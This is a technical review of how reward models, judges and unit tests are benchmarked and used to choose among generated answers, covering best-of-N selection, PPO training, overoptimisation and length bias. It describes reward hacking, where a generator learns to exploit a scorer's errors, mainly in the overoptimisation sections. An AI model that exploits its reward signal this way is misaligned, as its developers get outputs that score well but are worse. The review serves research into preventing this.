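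*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs right answers with wrong ones that are hard to spot. In one example, the wrong answer has Schrödinger's cat illustrating quantum entanglement instead of superposition. A reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48, the wrong one 4.47 and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66. Every answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in three of them (*easy*), the same style in three (*normal*) and the plainer style in three (*hard*).

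The leading model in October 2024, an earlier Skywork model, got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones, for an average of 70.1%. Judges have since done much better in mathematics than the leading models of 2024, with 86.4% in the *RIGHTDIFF* comparison.

PPE also measures agreement with people, using 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which 6,120 people voted on answers by 20 language models. In 2024 a group of language model judges agreed with 68.6% of the votes, and the best reward model agreed with 66.6%. No scorer could reach 100%, since people disagree about which of two answers is better.

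*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) drops the assumption that one answer is best for everyone. For each of its 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in style, including formality, length and technical detail, and then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. In a task about the term "armed robbery", one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A scorer that ignored the prompt would always prefer the same answer, so it would be right exactly one time in four. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether a scorer ranks the four answers in the same order when the request is reworded.

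| Scorer | Pairs | Best of four | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, writing out a ranking of all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, grading each answer separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

Among models of similar size, the best scalar model is the most accurate at comparing both two answers and four, but others are more consistent, keeping the same ranking for up to 60.4% of prompts when the wording changes. A judge almost 30 times as large matches its accuracy but changes its ranking far more often when the wording changes. Zhou and Li count ties as errors, which probably lowers the score of the judge that grades each answer separately, while RewardBench 2 gives half a point for a two-way tie.

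Zhou and Li conclude from the drop between the first two columns that high accuracy on pairs may not carry over to choosing among several answers. But under the bell-curve assumption, a scorer that picks the better answer in 70% of pairs would pick the best of four answers 47% of the time, so most scorers would show a drop of about this size. *RMGAP* varies style, not correctness, so it is more useful for choosing a scorer for a chatbot than for choosing a verifier.

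### Predicting best-of-N

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N performance. They drew 16 answers per prompt from the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tests, which included mathematics, code and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average results of their chosen answers. The benchmark's factuality domain was the best single predictor, and its mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and code particularly well.

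The benchmark is less useful to a developer choosing between two good reward models. The 113 models varied widely in quality, and a wide range raises the correlation. Malik and colleagues list separate results for 17 of their own reward models, three of which they trained on reversed preferences. The correlation works out at 0.92 across all 17, but 0.66 without those three.

They also chose a weak generator because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The 0.87 therefore doesn't show how well the benchmark would predict results for a strong generator on problems that are hard for it.

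In theory, a scorer that orders every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-N. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Such a scorer gives its highest score to the best candidate in any batch, so best-of-N picks that candidate. For imperfect scorers, accuracy on pairs isn't enough to predict the result, as the earlier example of the strict and lenient scorers showed.

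### Why a good ranker can be a poor teacher

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes answers, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Malik and colleagues used a standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of the 17 reward models, which they had built from different starting models and preference datasets. The table shows five of these reward models. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable.

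| Starting model and preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at selecting outputs, but PPO training with it barely raised the generator's score above its initial 54.1. The reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced almost as good a generator as the one that scored 67.9. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the generator's score after PPO is 0.72. Excluding the three trained on reversed preferences, it is −0.72.

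The reward models worked best in PPO training when they came from the same model family as the generator and had been trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the existing one. For best-of-N, they consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to existing reward models.

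Razin and colleagues explain mathematically why ordering answers correctly isn't enough for training. Suppose a generator nearly always writes one of three answers, each equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Best-of-N would return the same answer with either model. In training, however, the change in an answer's probability depends on how far its score is from the average, so the second model's effect is 40 times weaker.

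They call the variance of the scores over the generator's own answers the *reward variance*. If $V$ is its average over the training prompts, the time $t$ needed for any given improvement satisfies

$$t \ \ge\ \frac{c}{V^{1/3}}$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the improvement and on the generator. If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying every score by a constant would raise the variance, but developers usually bring scores to a common scale, and a reward model can still give widely different scores to rare answers and nearly equal ones to likely answers. Since the likely answers depend on the generator, a reward model that teaches one generator well may teach another very slowly.

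In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a generator with 2.8 billion parameters and treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth. One reward model they tested kept ArmoRM's order exactly but squeezed the scores together. The generator improved more slowly with it than with reward models that ordered only 59 to 66% of the generator's answer pairs correctly. Improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own answers. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because the generator eventually learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Low variance may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models did badly in PPO, but Malik and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this.

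Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) reported a similar mismatch for judges that compare short stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a story-writing model. The 250-step version agreed with 79.2% of the reference labels and the 300-step version with 82.3%, but the 250-step version produced the better writer. Judges that reasoned before deciding were also more accurate than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings.

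Reward variance doesn't directly explain these results, since the judges gave preferences rather than scores. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Another language model, trained on Reddit votes, decided which stories were better. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, it chose the stories from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show which stories were better. In one setting, 94% of the stories from verdict-only training opened with the same line. The experiment didn't cover best-of-N, so it is no reason to prefer a less accurate judge for selection.

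Frick and colleagues found a closer link between benchmark scores and training results. They used each of nine reward models to choose preference pairs for training a Llama chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without computing rewards. People then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting chatbots. Across the nine, ratings based on these votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the reward models' PPE scores and a negative correlation with their scores on the original RewardBench. Four of the nine chatbots rated slightly below the chatbot before DPO. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after PPO, but with only four reward models, this could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

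### Testing on one's own candidates

A scorer's accuracy can depend heavily on where the answers come from. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from a public dataset. It ordered 76% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs from their own generator. Another model, trained on the generator's answers, ordered 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the generator pairs correctly. A benchmark made from the public answers would have favoured the first model, even though the second was the better choice for use with that generator.

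A developer choosing a scorer for selection should use benchmarks only to draw up a shortlist, looking at results in the domain closest to the task, and then test the shortlist on candidates from the generator the pipeline will use. For example, they could draw 16 candidates for each of 200 prompts, have five scorers each choose one per prompt, and label only the chosen answers. This takes at most 1,000 labels, and fewer when scorers choose the same answer, whereas labelling every candidate would take 3,200. If exactly one of two scorers chooses correctly on 15% of the prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about five percentage points.

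The test should use the same number of candidates as the developer plans to use in practice, because the better scorer at two candidates can be the worse one at 16. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, so the test for a pipeline that mixes several generators needs candidates from all of them. Where final answers can be matched, the developer should also test majority voting, which can beat a scorer used alone.

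## How scorers fail as conditions change

A labelled test measures a scorer on a fixed number of candidates from one generator. If the pipeline later draws more candidates, the scorer's rare errors and any preference for long answers have more influence on its choices. If the developer switches to a stronger generator, wrong answers can become harder to detect.

### Selecting from more candidates

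The top score in a batch is high partly because the answer is good and partly because the scorer overrates it. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer of 16 is then about 2.5 points above average in score but only 1.25 in quality. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Quality still improves with more candidates, but only half as much as the score. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, however, the top answers in huge batches win mostly because they are overrated, and their quality falls back towards the average. Researchers call this *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*.

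Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treating its scores as the truth. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled. A generator then wrote up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, a proxy picked one, and the gold model scored that answer.

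To express how heavy the selection was, they used the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the selected answers' distribution is from the generator's own. An answer that outscores a share $u$ of the generator's answers becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely under best-of-N. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For 1,000 candidates this is 6.9 − 1.0, or 5.9, and for 60,000 it is 10.0. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score of the chosen answer, relative to the generator's average, followed

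$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. If $\alpha$ were 4 and $\beta$ were 1, for example, the best N would be about 150. Best-of-10 would achieve 83% of the maximum gain, best-of-1,000 would achieve 95%, and best-of-60,000 would achieve 66%. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it predicted results well up to N = 60,000.

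Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. They compared only two generator sizes. The generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

They also show that independent, bell-shaped errors can't make the gold score decline. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. When answers are either right or wrong, such a decline requires an ROC curve that is not concave. A weakness of the experiment is that the gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so human judgments might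 differ from a proxy's scores in ways that the gold model's scores don't.

Later work found the same pattern with newer models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. The argument presumably assumes that the scorer makes serious errors among its top scores, since with a perfect scorer, the accuracy of the selected answers never falls as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that best-of-N results rose and then fell.

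### Bounds on the loss

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove bounds on how much quality can be lost by using an imperfect scorer. The bounds depend on two quantities. The scorer's error $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's answers. The *coverage coefficient* $C$, which is different from pass@N, measures how much more often an ideal policy would write good answers than the generator does. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy writes only correct ones, and $C$ is 1/π, where π is the base accuracy. For example, $C$ is 20 at a base accuracy of 5%.

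For right-or-wrong answers and N of at least $C$, the loss compared with always being correct is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$e^{-N/C} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term reflects the chance that the batch contains no correct answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an overrated answer up to N times as likely as it was under the generator. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is wrong but gets a perfect score, and the scorer makes no other errors, so $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001. If $C$ is 20 and we ignore the constant, the bound is 0.41 at N = 20, 0.11 at N = 90 and 0.32 at N = 1,000. The bound at N = 1,000 overstates the loss in this case, since a batch of that size contains an overrated answer only about 10% of the time. However, Huang and colleagues prove that for some scorers the loss does grow with the square root of N.

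If answers can earn partial credit, the first term may fall only as fast as $C/N$. The loss can then be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the best N. The best possible method achieves a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$, and no method can do better in general because the worst-case loss is always at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the two losses are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

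*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* gives an exact result for scorers that only accept or reject. It sets a limit $B$ on the coverage coefficient of the pipeline's own answers, which restricts how far they can depart from the generator's distribution. Within that limit, the highest accuracy that even a perfect scorer would allow is

$$m = \pi + \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)(B-1)}$$

or 1 if this exceeds 1. The real scorer falls short of it by

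$$\text{loss} = (m-\pi)\,(1-kJ), \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where $k$ depends on the base accuracy, the share of candidates the scorer accepts and, for some values, the limit. In the running example (base accuracy 0.3, TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1), a loose limit gives $m = 1$ and $k = 0.3/0.34$. The loss is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.88 × 0.8), or 21%, which is the gap between 100% and the familiar ceiling of 79%. With a limit of 2, a perfect scorer could reach 76% and the example scorer reaches 65%. The pipeline stays within the limit by sometimes returning a candidate that the scorer rejected.

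As the limit loosens, the loss at first grows with $\sqrt{B-1}$, because a perfect scorer would benefit more from the extra freedom than the real one does. The loss then falls if the scorer accepts fewer candidates than are correct. Once the limit is too loose to have any effect, the loss stays constant. Experiments with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters matched the predicted curves.

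The two analyses differ on large N because they assume different selection methods. An accept-or-reject scorer treats all accepted candidates alike, so a rare overrated answer is no more likely to be selected than any other accepted one, and accuracy levels off. Best-of-N always selects the overrated answer, so accuracy can decline.

### Remedies for overoptimisation

The simplest remedy is to cap N where accuracy peaks on labelled prompts. A limit $B$ on the coverage coefficient also implies a cap. If $B$ is 2 and the base accuracy is 0.3, even a perfect scorer may choose among at most three candidates, because four would give an accuracy of 76.0% and the limit allows 75.8%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best N or the best setting of *soft best-of-N*, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher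 scores.

Soft selection doesn't always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates and four degrees of softness. No setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violating safety constraints under every type of scorer error. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

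Huang and colleagues propose a regularised choice that limits how much selection can favour any one answer. It gives each candidate a weight of

$$w = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the score, $\beta$ sets the caution, and $\lambda$ makes the average weight equal to 1. The method then draws candidates with probabilities proportional to their weights. Suppose four candidates score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0 and the probabilities are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\lambda$ is 0.55, and the probabilities are 87.5% and 12.5% for the top two and zero for the others.

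If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, no weight can exceed 11. An overrated answer that the generator writes once in 10,000 attempts is therefore returned about 0.1% of the time, however large N is. Under best-of-N, the chance of returning it would approach 100% as N grows.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using Phi-3-Mini, a small model from 2024, to generate up to 8,192 candidates per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K's school-level maths problems relative to generating a single answer, with margins of about ±1.

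| Reward model | Best-of-N | Regularised choice |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The regularised choice prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two best. The comparison also favoured it, because Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each case but kept N fixed for best-of-N. On MMLU and MATH, many differences were within the margin of error. A possible explanation from the theory is that a well-chosen N already makes best-of-N nearly optimal for right-or-wrong answers. Huang and colleagues expect larger gains on tasks such as proofs, where the reasoning also counts.

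*From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each score, which penalises answers unfamiliar to the reward model. In its experiments, results kept improving as N grew. The method depends on the estimate being high for overrated answers, but a reward model can also overrate a familiar-looking answer, for which the estimate may be low.

### Length and style

A scorer has a length bias if it gives longer answers higher scores than their quality justifies. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and studies four other features: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap. A correlation between score and length does not establish a bias, because longer answers may be better.

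Benchmarks avoid this by using pairs in which style and quality conflict, such as RM-Bench's hard comparisons. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter or less formatted answer. It also uses JudgeBiasBench, which has separate tests for length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness.

A scorer's bias has more effect when the top answer is picked from a larger set. If scores and lengths follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4 within a prompt, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 0.7 standard deviations longer than a typical one, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is 1.3 longer. With a correlation of 0.1, the figures are about 0.2 and 0.3.

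A common correction for length bias fits a curve of score against length over many answers and subtracts it from every score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested this on five reward models. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over all prompts together, but within single prompts it rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on one set of prompts and from 0.076 to 0.096 on another. Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so the correction had not reduced the bias that affects which answer is selected.

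Correcting a scorer for length can bias it towards short answers when prompts that call for long answers also tend to get higher scores. Suppose scores rise by one point per 100 words across prompts, but length has no effect on scores within a prompt. Two equally good answers to the same prompt, one of 200 words and one of 300, both score 5. Subtracting the overall trend puts the longer one a point lower. A developer should therefore fit and test a correction on differences between answers to the same prompt.

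*Reward Bias Substitution* had more success with a method that removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's hidden states. This reduced reliance on length within prompts, but the paper also argues that correcting one bias can shift selection towards another, such as formatting. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the correlation between scores and length never fell after correction in four comparisons, and in one it rose clearly, from 0.37 to 0.44.

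Trivial inputs can also raise some judges' false positive rates, as Gupta and Joshi report.

### Unit tests and stronger generators

Unit tests stay the same whichever generator wrote the program. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied pipelines that sample programs until one passes. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks, as the scorer, and checked whether programs were actually correct with the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution also rounded them down, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

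Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some weak models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

Iyengar replicated the study in 2026 but measured the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval+, this false positive rate rose with the generator's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+, and three generators showed the same order on CodeContests.

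Both results can hold because Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas the FPR is the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and has an FPR of 1.5%, and a strong model is right 85% of the time and has an FPR of 31%. If the tests pass every correct program, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's, because the weak model makes far more mistakes for each correct program.

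The false positive rate probably rises because a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, such as mishandling an empty list, while a weak model's programs often fail on ordinary inputs. The mix of tasks may also contribute, since a strong model's remaining errors may fall mostly on tasks with poor tests.

### Why a few attempts can be best

If a wrong program does harm, further attempts can do more harm than good even when generating them costs nothing. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and an attempt succeeds 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table, calculated from these numbers, shows how often the pipeline stops at each attempt with a correct or a wrong program.

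| Attempt | Stops with a correct program | Stops with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

Most easy tasks are finished after one attempt, so hard tasks make up 83% of those that reach a second attempt and 97% of those that reach a third. On hard tasks, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than correct. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a correct one, the pipeline should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one, and if the harm is more than about five times the benefit, it shouldn't use this generator at all.

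Stroebl and colleagues found much the same with 200 real programs per task. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. With smaller penalties, the best limit varied considerably between models. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the tasks were short with limited tests, so the exact numbers won't carry over to current agents. But the reason for stopping early applies whenever the tasks that remain unsolved have lower precision.

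### Do learned scorers have the same problem?

Language models that return only a verdict have a similar weakness. *Variation in Verification* paired its 15 verifiers with 15 generators. As the generators got stronger, the verifiers accepted nearly all correct answers but rejected far fewer wrong ones. The trend held with a much larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and with different prompts. The paper suggests that weak generators make mistakes that are easier to catch, such as contradicting themselves. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a verifier's FPR, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83%.

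Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer. If the generator is right 30% of the time and the verifier's false positive rate (FPR) is 32%, then 57% of accepted answers are correct, 27 points more than with no verifier. If the generator is right 80% of the time and the FPR is 83%, then 83% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of only 3 points. If the FPR had stayed at 32%, 93% would have been correct.

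Scorers that give continuous scores are easier to adapt, since a new threshold removed the effect for the 19 reward models in Iyengar's test. However, that test compared only two Llama generators on mathematics problems. A new threshold also can't help if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well, as in Frick and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini.
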